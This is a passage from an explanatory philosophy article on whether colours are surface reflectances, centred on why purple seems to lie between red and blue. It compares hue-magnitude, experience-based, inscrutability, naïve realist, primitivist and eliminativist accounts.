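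For purple, the average of red and blue falls well below MacAdam's curve but close to the curve of a duller Munsell purple. Cosson then used only averaging to predict two hues for which MacAdam provides no curves. The average of blue and green closely follows the curve of a Munsell teal. The average of yellow and green follows the curve of a Munsell lime, except between about 520 and 600 nm, where the two differ noticeably.

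Cosson fitted the additive formula to the purple curve it was supposed to predict. The averaging rule has no numbers to adjust, but he adopted it after seeing how it performed on purple and orange, so only teal and lime are new tests of it. He judged the matches by eye, using one Munsell chip for each hue, and did not check how closely the average of an unsuitable pair of curves would match. Munsell purples also vary in lightness and vividness, so being free to choose the chip made a good match easier to find.

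Part of the result is unsurprising, given how light mixes. A surface whose reflectance is the average of a red one and a blue one sends the eye an equal mixture of the light from each, which should look purple. Actual purple things need not have curves of that shape, because surfaces with quite different reflectances can match in colour, but Cosson's comparison with the Munsell chip is evidence that at least one does.

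Averaging lets physicalists explain how purple's reflectance could be a mixture of red's and blue's. But the reflectances of any two colours can be averaged. The average of MacAdam's orange and purple should look pinkish red, so by the same reasoning red would be a mixture too. Cosson could reply that this average does not reproduce the red curve, because it reflects 30 per cent of the light at 400 nm, compared with 6 per cent for a typical red. But the average of red and blue does not reproduce MacAdam's purple either. The model is better evidence that purple's reflectance lies between those of red and blue than that it is a mixture of them.

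Cosson accepts that a version of Pautz's objection remains. MacAdam's blue and green curves have similar shapes, as do his yellow and red ones, although people are supposed to find the unique hues as different from one another as hues can be.

The averaged purple does, however, show how much the comparison depends on the choice of example. Its plain distance from MacAdam's blue is only 0.54, slightly less than the 0.58 between blue and green, which reverses Pautz's result. MacAdam's purple is much lighter than his blue, and plain distance counts the difference in lightness as well as the difference in hue. The correlation measure, which ignores overall level, still puts blue closer to green than to purple. Each reflectance-type contains a great many curves, so comparing one from each cannot establish how similar the types are.

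### Whether "similar" changes its meaning

The argument also assumes that "similar" means the same thing when people compare colours as when they compare reflectances. Davies questions this with the example of an unusually large mouse. We can say that the mouse is big and that the animal is not big, but it would be absurd to conclude that the mouse and the animal are two different things. "Big" means big for a mouse in the first claim and big for an animal in the second.

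"Similar" can shift in the same way. Davies cites the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that two people can be both very alike and very different, depending on which respects matter. W. V. Quine's example is the marsupial mouse, which is more similar to an ordinary mouse than to a kangaroo by everyday standards, but more similar to a kangaroo by a zoologist's standards. Perhaps blue is more similar to purple than to green by everyday standards but not by the standards of optics. Both comparisons could then be true of the same three properties, and the structural-mismatch argument would be invalid.

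Davies does not think this objection is enough to save colour physicalism, because its opponents can restate the argument with a fixed meaning:

1. When an ordinary speaker says "Blue is more similar to purple than to green", what she says is true.
2. It is true if and only if blue, purple and green stand in relation X, where X is whatever relation her words express on that occasion.
3. If colour physicalism is true, what she says is true if and only if the three reflectance-types stand in relation X.
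4. The three reflectance-types do not stand in relation X.
5. Therefore, colour physicalism is false.

This version is valid, but its premise about the reflectance-types is harder to defend. The same is true of the mouse argument: if "big" means big for a mouse throughout, it is false that the animal is not big. Likewise, it is no longer enough to show that the blue and purple reflectances differ by the standards of optics. Opponents of physicalism have to show that these reflectances fail the standard people use for colours, and they cannot do that by looking at MacAdam's curves unless it is clear what that standard is.

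Pautz gives a reason to think the standard is general. He imagines islanders who see only black, white and grey but have learned to compare other qualities, such as tastes and sounds. One of them hears about the hues and guesses that blue resembles purple more than green. Pautz thinks the guess is clearly true. If so, the islander's general idea of resemblance already applies to colours, and physicalists cannot invent a special relation for them. Lewis's point makes this less certain, because a general idea of resemblance may not specify which respects count. The guess could be true because the islander means whatever relation people with colour vision have in mind.

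Physicalists can respond by specifying relation X. Byrne and Hilbert, for example, say that blue and purple things share a hue-magnitude, an amount of blueness. Davies instead says that the reflectance-types stand in relation X, though no description in optical terms would reveal it. Others reject the second premise of the restated argument and hold that remarks about the similarity of colours are really about the similarity of colour experiences.

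## The reply that objects have amounts of red and blue

Byrne and Hilbert propose that purple and blue things share a physical feature that green things lack. If they are right, the structural-mismatch argument fails. They think the feature is easy to miss if we assume that a purple cloth looks to have just one property, a particular shade of purple.

People's descriptions of colours suggest that they see more than this. They say one chip has more blue and less red in it than another, and when researchers ask for percentages, different people give similar answers. Byrne and Hilbert find such descriptions puzzling because an object either has a property or lacks it, so if red is a property, nothing can have 40 per cent of it. They conclude that visual experience represents magnitudes, which objects have to different degrees, just as they have different lengths.

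### Magnitudes and rectangles

Byrne and Hilbert define a magnitude as a set of properties together with a ratio scale. For length, the set contains being two inches long, being six inches long and so on, and the scale gives each of these a number. Changing the unit multiplies all the numbers by the same factor, so if one stick is twice as long as another in feet, it is also twice as long in metres. Everyday temperature scales don't preserve ratios in this way. The number for 20°C is twice the number for 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

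A description can pick out a length without giving any information about how it compares with other lengths. Someone who learns that one plank is three feet long and another is two feet long can work out which is longer. She can't if she learns only that the first is as long as stick x and the second as long as stick y, even if those sticks measure three feet and two feet. Byrne and Hilbert think colour experience is like the description in feet, because it represents colours in a way that includes how they compare. This, they say, is why anyone can see that purple is more like blue than like green.

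They explain how this works by comparing hue to the shape of a rectangle. A rectangle's size here means the sum of its height and width. If one rectangle is 1 cm high and 3 cm wide, its height is 25 per cent of its size. If another is 1 cm high and 4 cm wide, its height is 20 per cent of its size. Anyone who knows the two percentages can tell that the second rectangle is skinnier without knowing the size of either.

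The four hue-magnitudes are redness (R), yellowness (Y), greenness (G) and blueness (B). An object's total hue is the sum of its four amounts, and experience represents each amount as a proportion of that total. A purple object might look 55 per cent R and 45 per cent B, and a tomato 80 per cent R and 20 per cent Y. Hurvich and Jameson also expressed hue in percentages, but theirs described responses in the visual system rather than properties of objects.

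On this view, purple is a mixture in the sense that anything that looks purple looks to have both R and B, whereas a red object can look to have R alone. Both amounts belong to the whole surface, just as height and width belong to the whole rectangle, so the view doesn't need anything like Brentano's tiny squares. Byrne and Hilbert reject the idea that an orange object consists of smaller red and yellow objects in the way that a bouquet consists of red and yellow flowers.

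### Physical amounts of hue

For this to help colour physicalism, the hue-magnitudes have to be physical. Byrne and Hilbert illustrate how they could be, using the two subtractions from the simplest opponent-process theory. They consider an object under a lamp with equal power at every wavelength and ask how strongly the reflected light would stimulate each type of cone:

- The object has some R if the light would stimulate the L-cones more than the M-cones, and some G if it would stimulate the M-cones more.
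- The object has some Y if the light would stimulate the L-cones and M-cones together more than the S-cones, and some B if it would stimulate the S-cones more.

The greater the difference, the greater the amount. Three invented objects show how the percentages follow:

| Object | L | M | S | L − M | (L + M) − S | Proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.00 | +0.30 | −0.30 | R 50%, B 50% |
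| Blue | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.85 | −0.05 | −0.60 | B 92%, G 8% |
| Green | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.88 | −0.30 | +0.02 | G 94%, Y 6% |

The blue object, for example, has 0.60 of B and 0.05 of G, so B makes up 92 per cent of its total hue of 0.65.

The purple and blue objects both have B, and the green one has none. Byrne and Hilbert take this to be the respect in which blue is more similar to purple than to green. But the blue and green objects also share some G, which the purple one lacks. If sharing a magnitude were enough, this blue would also be more similar to green than to purple.

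Byrne and Hilbert partly avoid the problem by comparing whole categories. All blue-looking and purple-looking objects appear to have the magnitude B, but not all green-looking ones do. Blue and green have no such magnitude in common, because some blues have no G. Pautz similarly says that being blue and being purple each imply belonging to a common hue-type, but being green does not.

This still doesn't account for individual shades, or for comparisons within a category. Davies's example is that scarlet is more similar to fire-engine red than to vermilion. All three presumably have a lot of R and some Y, so the magnitudes they share cannot explain why scarlet is closer to one than to the other.

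A finer test measures how much the proportions in two objects overlap, by adding up the smaller of the two percentages for each magnitude they share. The blue and purple objects overlap by 50 per cent, and the blue and green ones by only 8. The purple object also overlaps by 50 per cent with a pure red and not at all with the green, as the similarity claim requires. Overlap is not a complete measure, because a pure red has none with either pure yellow or pure green, although yellow is nearer to red on the hue circle. Treating R and G as opposite directions on one scale, and Y and B as opposite directions on another, would correct this.

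These definitions apply only to surfaces that reflect light, but a purple lamp can look the same colour as a purple cloth. Byrne and Hilbert therefore extend reflectance to "productance", which compares all the light leaving a surface, including any that it emits or transmits, with the light falling on it. Suppose a lamp reflects 20 per cent of the light at some wavelength and emits 5 units. If 10 units fall on it, its productance is (2 + 5) / 10 = 0.7. If 100 units fall on it, its productance is 0.25, so productance is always relative to a particular illumination.

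In a commentary published with the article, Jakab and McLaughlin object that a firefly glowing in total darkness would have no productance, because the formula would require dividing by zero. Byrne and Hilbert (2003) reply in *Color realism redux* that productance does not depend on the actual illumination, so the firefly's productance relative to daylight is the same at midnight as at noon.

### What makes purple reddish and bluish

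In one of the commentaries, Pautz first objects that the proposal gives the wrong account of what it takes for a colour to be a mixture. He discusses orange, but the argument is the same for purple. He takes the proposal to mean that a property is reddish-bluish if everything that looks to have it also looks to have R and B. If every circular thing happened to look purple, circularity would then be reddish-bluish, which is absurd.

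Requiring the connection to hold necessarily would rule out that case but allow others. For example, nothing could look prime in the sense that seven is prime, so it is trivially true that everything that looks prime looks reddish and bluish. Pautz adds that someone who calls a shade of orange reddish-yellowish is describing the shade itself, not a complicated relation between the shade and perceivers.

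Byrne and Hilbert reply that Pautz misdescribes their view. They say that tangerines, not properties, are reddish-yellowish, and that being orange is the same thing as having R and Y in roughly equal proportion. By the same reasoning, being purple is having R and B in roughly equal proportion. This claim answers the examples of circles and primes without mentioning perceivers. It means that purple can be a physical property only if R and B are physical too.

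### Whether anything physical could be redness

Pautz's second objection is that no physical property is suitable. One candidate for a given degree of redness is the set of all reflectances that objects with that degree have. But one such set cannot be twice as great as another in the way that one object can be twice as reddish as another. A second candidate is a relation between the amounts of light a surface reflects in different parts of the spectrum. Against this, Pautz cites evidence that equal steps in perceived yellowness do not correspond to equal steps in the physical quantity, just as equal steps in pitch do not correspond to equal steps in a sound's frequency.

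Byrne and Hilbert answer that Pautz confuses properties with how we represent them. They point out that four degrees Fahrenheit is twice two degrees, and that nobody concludes from this that temperatures are not properties, even though one property cannot be double another.

Temperature is a poor example, because Byrne and Hilbert had already excluded the everyday temperature scales from their definition of a magnitude on the grounds that they have no privileged zero. In Celsius, 4°F and 2°F are about −15.6 and −16.7, and neither is twice the other. Length would be a better example, because two two-foot sticks laid end to end match a four-foot stick, so the ratio corresponds to a physical fact.

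Similarly, on the simple version of R, averaging the reflectances of the purple object and a grey one gives a duller purple with exactly half as much R and B. The ratio is therefore physical, which answers part of Pautz's objection. But if people don't see the duller purple as half as red, either experience misrepresents the ratio or R is some other quantity.

Other evidence also indicates that R must be a different quantity. Jakab and McLaughlin point out that, according to the definitions, a surface that looks pure red should stimulate the S-cones exactly as much as the L-cones and M-cones together. On standard estimates, it stimulates the S-cones far less. The definitions also fail for pure greens and greys. Many purplish surfaces stimulate the S-cones less than the other two types together, so the definitions give these surfaces Y instead of B and classify them with orange. Kuehni, a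 colour scientist, adds that the difference between the L and M responses is not directly related to the unique hues.

Byrne and Hilbert accept all this and say they should have made clearer that the cone comparisons were never definitions. They used a very simple model to show that there is no obvious obstacle to hue-magnitudes being physical.

For a given observer, lamp and background, the amount of red the observer sees in a surface depends on its reflectance, so some rule must lead from reflectances to amounts of red. Byrne and Hilbert could say that R is whatever that rule measures, however complicated it is. Pautz would reply that adding coefficients and exponents to a formula produces a new way of assigning numbers to surfaces, not a new physical property. The dispute is therefore about whether a grouping and ordering of reflectances counts as physical when physics gives no reason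 to choose it. Byrne and Hilbert are willing to say that it does, but this makes their answer to the structural-mismatch argument less impressive, because one could find almost any order in surfaces by using a sufficiently complicated rule.

In *Colour Physicalism, Naïve Realism, and the Argument from Structure*, Allen (2015) also concludes that the proposal does not explain similarity or the division into unique and binary hues. He thinks a theory that keeps colours in the world without reducing them to reflectances does better.

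### Two people, one purple cloth

The lens of the eye yellows with age, and purple objects then look noticeably redder. A cloth that looks 45 per cent R to a young woman might look 55 per cent R to her grandfather. On Byrne and Hilbert's view, the cloth has only one proportion of R, so at least one of them is wrong.

In his commentary, Hardin argues that it makes no sense to call either of them wrong. We can test how well people judge length or weight because we can measure those things independently. We can't do that for hue-magnitudes, so we can establish only how far people agree. Defining the magnitudes by cone responses doesn't help, in Hardin's view, because the balance between the opponent systems differs from person to person. It also shifts within one person with the brightness of the light, the size of the stimulus and how long it lasts.

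The percentages also depend on the choice of units. Height and width are both lengths, so they have a common unit, but the definition of a magnitude does not provide one for R and B. If we measured R in units half as large, the purple object in the table would have 0.6 of R and 0.3 of B, making it 67 per cent R, although neither the object nor its appearance had changed. We could choose the units so that an evenly balanced purple is 50 per cent R, but people disagree about which purple that is.

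Byrne and Hilbert reply that we should expect small errors. An animal's senses can detect properties fairly well and still often mistake one for a very similar one, which does no harm if it makes no difference to the animal's life. They give an example from spatial vision. Some people have a larger image in one eye than in the other and misjudge whether a surface faces them squarely, but nobody concludes from this that surfaces have no orientation.

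Byrne and Hilbert admit that hue, unlike shape, has no independent tests, so they are prepared to accept "unknowable color facts", such as whether a particular chip is unique green. Hardin calls this "a damning admission" and compares it to believing in the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light waves, after experiments had failed to detect the earth's motion through it. Byrne and Hilbert answer that defenders of the ether had to explain away a failed prediction, whereas no experiment has ruled out the existence of unique green things.

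They also argue that such facts exist. Suppose a row of green chips runs from bluish to yellowish in tiny steps. The smaller the steps, the more likely it is that one of the chips is neither bluish nor yellowish, even if nobody can say which. Similarly, a detective can know that someone murdered Professor Plum without knowing who did it.

The argument works if each chip is bluish, yellowish or neither, independently of who is looking, but Hardin denies this. The murder is also a poor comparison, because we know what would make a suspect guilty even when we have no evidence. Averill similarly argues that if the facts about unique green are like the facts about the murder, Byrne and Hilbert should explain how someone could discover them, at least in theory.

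Byrne and Hilbert's position is also harder to defend for people than for other species. They allow that a goldfish and a human can see different colours in the same surface and both be right, because every surface belongs to infinitely many reflectance-types. Jakab and McLaughlin would say the same about people, so the cloth would be one purple for the young woman and another for her grandfather, just as a food can be digestible for one animal and not for another. Byrne and Hilbert reject this because it would make colour illusions very rare.

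### Amounts that depend on human eyes

Even if the cone comparisons were only an illustration, human vision determines which reflectances count as having R, and Huettel, Polger and Riley argue that this makes colours depend on perceivers after all. They compare a reflectance-type to the set of things between two and three feet away from themselves. Each thing in the set exists whether or not they do, but the set's membership changes as they move.

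The comparison fails in the simple model because a surface's R doesn't have to change when people's eyes do. To calculate how strongly a surface's light would stimulate the L-cones, we multiply the surface's reflectance at each wavelength by the L-cones' sensitivity there and add up the results. Once we have fixed the list of sensitivities, the calculation no longer depends on eyes, so it would give the same result for a garnet even if humans had never evolved. Byrne and Hilbert make the same point about the Standard Observer, a set of colour-matching data from 1931 that assigns coordinates even to reflectances nobody has seen.

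The amounts therefore don't depend on perceivers, although the choice of those amounts does. In a commentary, Myin objects that this makes the idea of a physical property too broad, because we can define temperature without mentioning thermometers, whereas the hue-magnitudes rely on facts about human perceivers. Davies accepts that reflectance-types reflect human interests but denies that they consist in relations to human experience. Davies's reply seems right, and it is all that colour physicalism needs to hold that a purple cloth stays purple in an empty room.

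The dependence matters more for the claim about composition. Huettel and colleagues ask why there are four hue-magnitudes rather than more or fewer, and nothing about the surfaces explains that number. Other comparisons define magnitudes that are just as physical. With the alternative pair described earlier, S − 2M and 2L − S, the same purple object counts as unmixed.

Byrne and Hilbert can say that human experience represents R and B and not the alternatives. But then purple counts as a mixture because of how people represent surfaces, and the surfaces alone do not explain why it counts as one.

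### If Hering was wrong

Byrne and Hilbert say that their proposal does not require opponent-process theory, though the two fit together well. The theory describes a "red response" and a "blue response" without explaining what it means for a colour to look like a combination of red and blue. On their proposal, it means that the object looks as if it has some R and some B. The theory, in turn, suggests how the visual system could work out those proportions from the cones' signals.

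If the brain has no red-green and yellow-blue processes, vision can't use them to work out the proportions. The rest of the proposal could still be true, because experience could represent R and B by some other mechanism.

The proposal does need Hering's claim that people see hues as amounts of red, yellow, green and blue. Two findings therefore threaten it more than the failure to find the right cells does. Bosten and Boehm found that people can rate colours just as reliably in teal, purple, orange and lime. Malkoc and colleagues found that differences between people in how they rate a purple are almost unrelated to differences in how they rate a red or a blue. If the R in reds and the R in purples were one magnitude, someone who sees unusually little of it in reds might be expected to see less of it in purples too.

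If the claim about appearance is false, and purple is no more a mixture than red is, Byrne and Hilbert would have to give up the four hue-magnitudes. They could say instead that experience represents each object as having a position on the hue circle. Purple would then resemble red and blue because its position is between theirs. Hardin's argument from mixture would no longer need an answer, but physicalists would still have to find physical properties that are ordered in the same way as the hues.

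### Smells without basic categories

Pautz later objected that even if the reply works for colour, it works only for colour. Pautz says that Byrne and Hilbert themselves expect a single account to cover different kinds of perceptible quality, so that physicalism about colours, smells and tastes is either true of all three or true of none. To give the same reply for citral and limonene, which smell alike although their molecules differ, physicalists would need a basic smell-magnitude that the two citrus smells share.

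Pautz argues that smell has no basic categories corresponding to red, yellow, green and blue. Physicalists could introduce a magnitude of "citrusness", but they would need another magnitude for each new resemblance, and the list would explain nothing. Pautz notes that Byrne and Hilbert have not answered this version of the argument.

The objection is strongest against the claim that similarity is the sharing of a basic magnitude. The worked example showed that this claim is too simple for colour, where similarity also depends partly on the proportions. If similarity is closeness on several scales, none of them has to be basic, and smell could have dozens. But physicalists would have to say what those scales are and show that they measure something about molecules rather than about the nose. They at least have a rough model for colour, based on three types of cone, but have not yet proposed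 anything comparable for smell.

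## Other ways to keep colours in the world

The hue-magnitudes were an attempt to name a physical feature that purple and blue things share. Physicalists who doubt that anyone can name one have two other replies to the structural-mismatch argument. They can say that remarks about similar colours are really about similar experiences, or that reflectances have the right similarities even though nobody can see them in the reflectance curves. Other philosophers deny that colours are reflectances but still think that aubergines are purple. All of them want to save the view that colours, like shapes and sizes, belong to objects independently of any mind. *The Mind-Independence of Colour* (Allen, 2007) describes this as the view usually credited to ordinary people.

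### Similar experiences

Davies attributes the experience-based reply to the philosophers Sydney Shoemaker, David Lewis, Brian McLaughlin and Jonathan Cohen. On this reply, the second premise of the restated argument is false, because a remark about similar colours can be true even if the colours themselves do not stand in the right relation. Blue is more similar to purple than to green, on this view, because the experiences that blue things typically cause are more like those caused by purple things than those caused by green things. Purple lies between red and blue for the same kind of reason, and the reflectances need not be in any particular order.

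Purple can be a reflectance-type that aubergines would have even if nobody existed, while its place among the hues depends on the people who see it. A doctor can likewise call two poisons similar because they cause much the same illness, even though the poisons themselves are chemicals with very different molecules. This view of purple fits the evidence that researchers have found the order of the hues far more easily in the visual cortex than in surfaces. Pautz (2006), in *Can the physicalist explain colour structure in terms of colour experience?*, calls it the most popular response to the argument, but rejects it.

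Davies quotes one of Pautz's objections, that remarks about colour would then "not really say what they seem to say". Someone comparing three paint chips seems to be talking about the chips. Davies adds that this person would have to learn how the colours compare by attending to their own experiences, when looking at the chips seems to be enough.

Byrne objects that the reply gets the explanation backwards. If we ask why seeing something teal is like seeing something turquoise, the natural answer is that teal is like turquoise. Lewis was willing to say that people who located these relations in surfaces were wrong. A defender of the reply can also say that the two experiences are alike because the brain responds to teal and turquoise in similar ways.

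Not every physicalist can give that answer. If tracking representationalism is true, the reflectances that a brain state detects determine what an experience is like, so experiences of blue and purple should be no more alike than the reflectances are. The answer therefore works only if what an experience is like depends on more than the reflectances detected. Papineau (2023), for example, identifies colours with physical properties of objects in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, but takes the conscious character of experience to be intrinsic to the person.

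Byrne (2023), in *Papineau on Sensory Experience*, doubts that a physicalist about experience can find the similarities in people either. On that view, an alien scientist who studied only our internal physical properties would have to be able to recover all the similarities among colours and work out which hues are unique and which are binary. Recovering the similarities looks manageable, since Bohon and colleagues recovered the hue circle from cells in macaques. Telling unique hues from binary ones is harder, because nobody has found a neural response to purple that consists of a red part and a blue part. The experience-based reply is therefore better placed to explain the similarity claim than the composition claim.

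A related theory makes perceivers' responses part of the colours themselves. In the version Pautz describes, to be purple is to be disposed to cause a certain neural response in a certain kind of perceiver, and two such dispositions are similar if the responses are similar. So a statement that two colours are similar is still about the colours. The drawbacks are that purple becomes a relation between aubergines and brains, which is not how it looks, and that colours are no longer reflectance-types.

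### What Mary could not learn from optics

Davies's own reply keeps the sentence's ordinary meaning and rejects the premise about reflectance-types. On this inscrutability reply, the blue reflectance-type is more similar to the purple one than to the green one, but the standard descriptions in optics do not reveal this similarity. Failing to see it in MacAdam's curves would be evidence against it only if colour physicalism implied that it would show up there, which Davies denies.

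He models the reply on a well-known response to a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. In it, a scientist called Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Since she already knew every physical fact, the argument goes, she must have learned a non-physical one. Many physicalists answer that she has learned an old fact in a new way. In Davies's example, a person can know that Dame Edna is glamorous without knowing that Barry Humphries is, although they are the same person.

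Davies applies the same answer to surfaces. Suppose that Mary knows everything in optics about the blue, purple and green reflectance-types. When she first sees the colours, she learns that blue is more like purple than like green. This is a physical fact about reflectances, but she could not have learned it from optics alone.

Davies's best support comes from chemistry. Most people would say that diamonds are more like sapphires than like coal. Basic chemical formulae suggest that diamond is closer to coal, because both are carbon and sapphire is aluminium oxide. The similarity between diamond and sapphire appears only in formulae that show how the atoms are bonded. Biochemistry has harder cases, in which very different molecules have similar effects in the body and nearly identical ones have different effects. In one case Davies cites, closely related compounds differed by nearly eight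 orders of magnitude in how selectively they acted on two receptors. These differences depend entirely on chemical structure, yet the standard descriptions of that structure don't reveal them.

But biochemists have responded with descriptions designed to predict biological activity, and these do reveal many of the similarities. Davies accepts that similar descriptions might be possible for reflectances, and suggests that the hue-magnitudes could be seen as a first attempt. The chemical cases therefore support the fairly modest conclusion that the usual curves are the wrong place to look. This answers someone who relies on inspecting the curves, but it gives no positive reason to think that the similarity is there.

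Byrne considered and dismissed a reply of this kind in 2003. He argued that if only vision can detect some of the ways in which reflectances are alike, their nature is in a sense not wholly physical. This would be a dual-aspect theory, on which colours have a physical side and another side that only vision reveals. Davies answers that physicalists about experience face the same charge, because a new way of knowing a brain state might seem to require a new, non-physical property of that state. He expects whatever answer works for them to work for colour too. His defence therefore depends on theirs, so it would not help anyone who identifies colours with reflectances but thinks Mary's case shows that experience is not physical.

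Mary's discovery has a less mysterious explanation. Using optics alone, she could calculate how far apart the three reflectances are under every possible weighting of wavelengths, but she could not tell which weighting matches the similarity people see. This explanation answers Byrne, since everything about the surfaces is physical. But it also means that part of what she learns is about human vision, which brings the reply closer to the experience-based one.

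Pautz agrees with Davies that physicalists need not be able to deduce the similarities from optics, but he asks how the word "similar" comes to stand for a relation between reflectance-types. His islander, who has seen only black, white and grey, guesses correctly that blue is more like purple than like green. Infinitely many complicated relations between the three reflectance-types would make the guess true, and infinitely many equally complicated ones would make it false. Nothing in the islander's life seems to make "similar" stand for a relation of the first kind rather than the second. To answer this, Davies would have to say more about what the relation is, which the inscrutability reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

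Byrne has since moved closer to Davies. In 2023 he calls the similarity argument "dubious" because things are always similar in some respect, and blue can be closer to purple in chromatic respects but not in optical ones. This is again the suggestion that "similar" changes its meaning between the premises. Byrne's earlier charge can now be made against him, because he has to say what a chromatic respect is if it is not an optical one.

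### Colours that are not reflectances

The simplest way to avoid the mismatch is to deny that colours are reflectances. Keith Allen calls his version of this a naïve realist theory of colour. It is a theory of what colours are, unlike naïve realism about perception, which is a theory of what determines an experience's character. Allen's theory holds that colours are distinct from the physical properties of objects (Allen 2017, *Colour Constancy and the Mind-Independence of Colour*) but are there whether or not anyone is looking.

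On this view, as Pautz describes it, purple's resemblance to red and blue is a basic, unanalysable relation between the colours themselves. This accounts for the islander, who could learn the relation from greys, tastes and sounds and then apply it to hues he has never seen. The view explains the composition claim just as directly. In *Locating the Unique Hues*, Allen (2010) takes the natural reading of experience to be that some colours look mixed because they are mixed, just as some shapes look symmetrical because they are symmetrical.

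Theories of this kind are forms of primitivism. Cutter (2015), in *Sensory Experience and the Sensible Qualities*, prefers the term "non-reductionism" because a colour such as orange might be analysable into amounts of more basic hues that are themselves irreducible. Purple could then contain red and blue without being a reflectance. A strict primitivist, who holds that purple is simple, can still accept that it looks mixed. Ross (2010), in *Fitting color into the physical world*, points out that people who call orange a mixture do not mean that the surface has a red part and a yellow part, so in one sense the colour still looks simple.

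Ross, a physicalist, thinks that the way a colour looks lets us pick it out but does not tell us what it is, so a colour that looks simple may turn out to be a complex physical property. He argues that if colours really were as simple as they look, it would be a mystery how they fit into the physical world.

That mystery is especially awkward when it comes to causation, because an aubergine's reflectance and the lighting already determine what light reaches the eye, and that light affects the cones. If the aubergine's purple is a further property, there seems to be nothing left for it to cause. Cutter defends non-reductive realism but counts this causal competition among its main difficulties, along with the need to add properties that are not part of physics. On the other side, Watkins and Shech argue that colours are indispensable to scientific explanations.

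Allen's *What Are Colours?* allows naïve realists to hold different views about how colours are related to physical properties. They could say that an object's colour depends on its physical properties without being identical to any of them. That leaves the question of why blue and green reflectances, which are so alike, give rise to colours that are less alike than blue and purple. Naïve realists can say that this is just how things are, but then their theory is consistent with the mismatch without explaining it.

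Colin McGinn's version of primitivism includes a law connecting simple colours to perceivers. As Pautz describes it, an object has a simple colour if and only if, and because, it normally causes experiences of that colour in some normal perceivers under some normal conditions. The law implies that colours reliably match appearances, and that nothing was purple before there were creatures to whom things looked purple. Pautz objects that the law is a brute addition to everything else we know, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if objects acquired exactly the qualities that brains had begun to attribute to them. He also objects that if a lamp is neither clearly normal nor clearly abnormal, it will be indeterminate whether a chip has the exact shade it appears to have under that lamp.

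### Where the pure hues are

If the difference between pure and mixed hues belongs to objects, there is a fact about which blue contains no red and where purple begins. People with normal colour vision disagree about such boundaries. Allen reports that each person is fairly consistent, usually choosing the same pure hue to within 10 nm, and sometimes to within 2 nm. But in a study by Schefrin and Werner (1990), different people put pure green anywhere from 488 to 536 nm and pure blue anywhere from 465 to 495 nm, so some lights could be pure green to one person and pure blue to another.

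This creates three difficulties for Allen. If pure green is at the average of 509 nm, about 90 per cent of people see it in the wrong place. It is also unclear how anyone could find out where it really is, or what would make one group of perceivers right. Cohen argues that choosing one group would be ad hoc. He thinks a better theory lets them all be right, because it treats colours as relations to perceivers and viewing conditions. A chip could then be pure blue for one person and slightly purple for another. Pluralists get a similar result without relations by saying that the chip has both colours at once. In *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, Hilbert and Byrne (2017) reject Cohen's theory, saying it has "insuperable problems".

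Allen replies that the figures make the disagreement look larger than it is:

- Pure green is unusual. In the same study, pure yellow varied only from 568 to 589 nm.
- Equal steps in wavelength are not equal steps in colour. Neighbouring chips in the Munsell system, which look about equally different, are some 9 nm apart in the green part of the spectrum and 2.8 nm apart in the yellow part.
- The participants were between 13 and 74 years old, and the ageing lens shifts pure green towards shorter wavelengths. Studies of younger people alone did not find the overlap with blue.
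- Single-wavelength lights are rare outside laboratories. When the colour scientist Rolf Kuehni used Munsell chips, the choices for pure blue corresponded to only 475–481 nm and did not overlap with those for green.

The last point is weaker than the others, because the choices for pure green in Kuehni's study still ranged from 488 to 555 nm. In another study with chips, Webster and colleagues also did not find the reduced disagreement this explanation predicts.

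Allen's main answer is that people can be right about a colour in one respect and wrong in another. Two people may disagree about whether a chip is pure green or bluish green but agree that it is greenish. He concludes that normal perceivers see the colours of things correctly, "at least roughly speaking". Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin had objected, in response to a similar proposal, that people disagree even about broad categories. Someone who sees a yellow sample as orange agrees that it is yellowish but also, wrongly, sees red in it. Allen accepts this and argues that occasional errors of this kind are tolerable if agreement is otherwise widespread.

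The answer works well for the similarity claim. In Kuehni's data, the average pure blue and the average pure red were about 13 Munsell steps apart, further apart than any other neighbouring pair of pure hues, and people who disagree about the boundaries of purple still put it between the two. The problem remains for the composition claim. If one person sees a trace of red in a blue that looks pure to another, Allen, like Byrne and Hilbert, has to say that one of them is mistaken without being able to tell which.

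### If nothing is purple

Eliminativists such as Hardin hold that no physical object has a colour. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism and objective colour*, he thinks there are colour experiences but no coloured objects, because an object's apparent colour changes with the observer and the conditions, and there is no principled way to say which observers and conditions are normal. Byrne and Hilbert suspect that a view of this kind is the most popular among colour scientists.

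Pautz describes a form of eliminativism on which vision represents aubergines as purple, but nothing is purple, not even an image in the mind. Purple can still lie between red and blue, because colours could resemble each other even if nothing has them, just as complicated shapes can resemble each other even if nothing has those shapes. When people call an aubergine purple, they still convey something true about how it looks.

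Eliminativism would be the default only if attempts to identify colours with physical properties or with relations to perceivers failed, and if irreducible colours were harder to accept than the conclusion that everyone is wrong to think aubergines are purple. In *Color Primitivism*, Byrne and Hilbert are surprised that philosophers often go straight from the first condition to the second, given that philosophers of mind have become much more willing to accept irreducible properties.

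Pautz does argue for the second step. He says eliminativism is simpler because it does not need something like McGinn's law, as a theory with simple colours in objects does. He adds that smells and pains are also poor candidates for physical properties of the things that seem to have them, and that evolution favours useful senses, whether or not they are accurate. These points are reasonable, but the argument from simplicity has less force against Allen, who holds that colours do not depend on how things look to anyone.

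Eliminativists also have to explain how the brain represents a quality that nothing has ever had. Pautz compares this to hallucinating an unfamiliar shape. The comparison is imperfect because a simple hue has no components, unlike an unfamiliar shape, which can be built from familiar lines and angles.

### What makes the sentence true

"Purple is between red and blue" comes out true on every one of these views, for different reasons:

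| View | What makes the sentence true | Are aubergines purple? |
|---|---|---|
| Hue-magnitudes | Purple things share an amount of red with red things and an amount of blue with blue things | Yes |
| Experience-based reply | Experiences of purple resemble experiences of red and of blue | Yes |
| Inscrutability reply | The reflectance-types are similar in a way that optics does not reveal | Yes |
| Allen's naïve realism | The colours themselves are similar, and they are not reflectances | Yes |
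| McGinn's primitivism | The simple qualities are similar | Yes, because they normally look purple |
| Eliminativism | The qualities are similar, though nothing has them | No |

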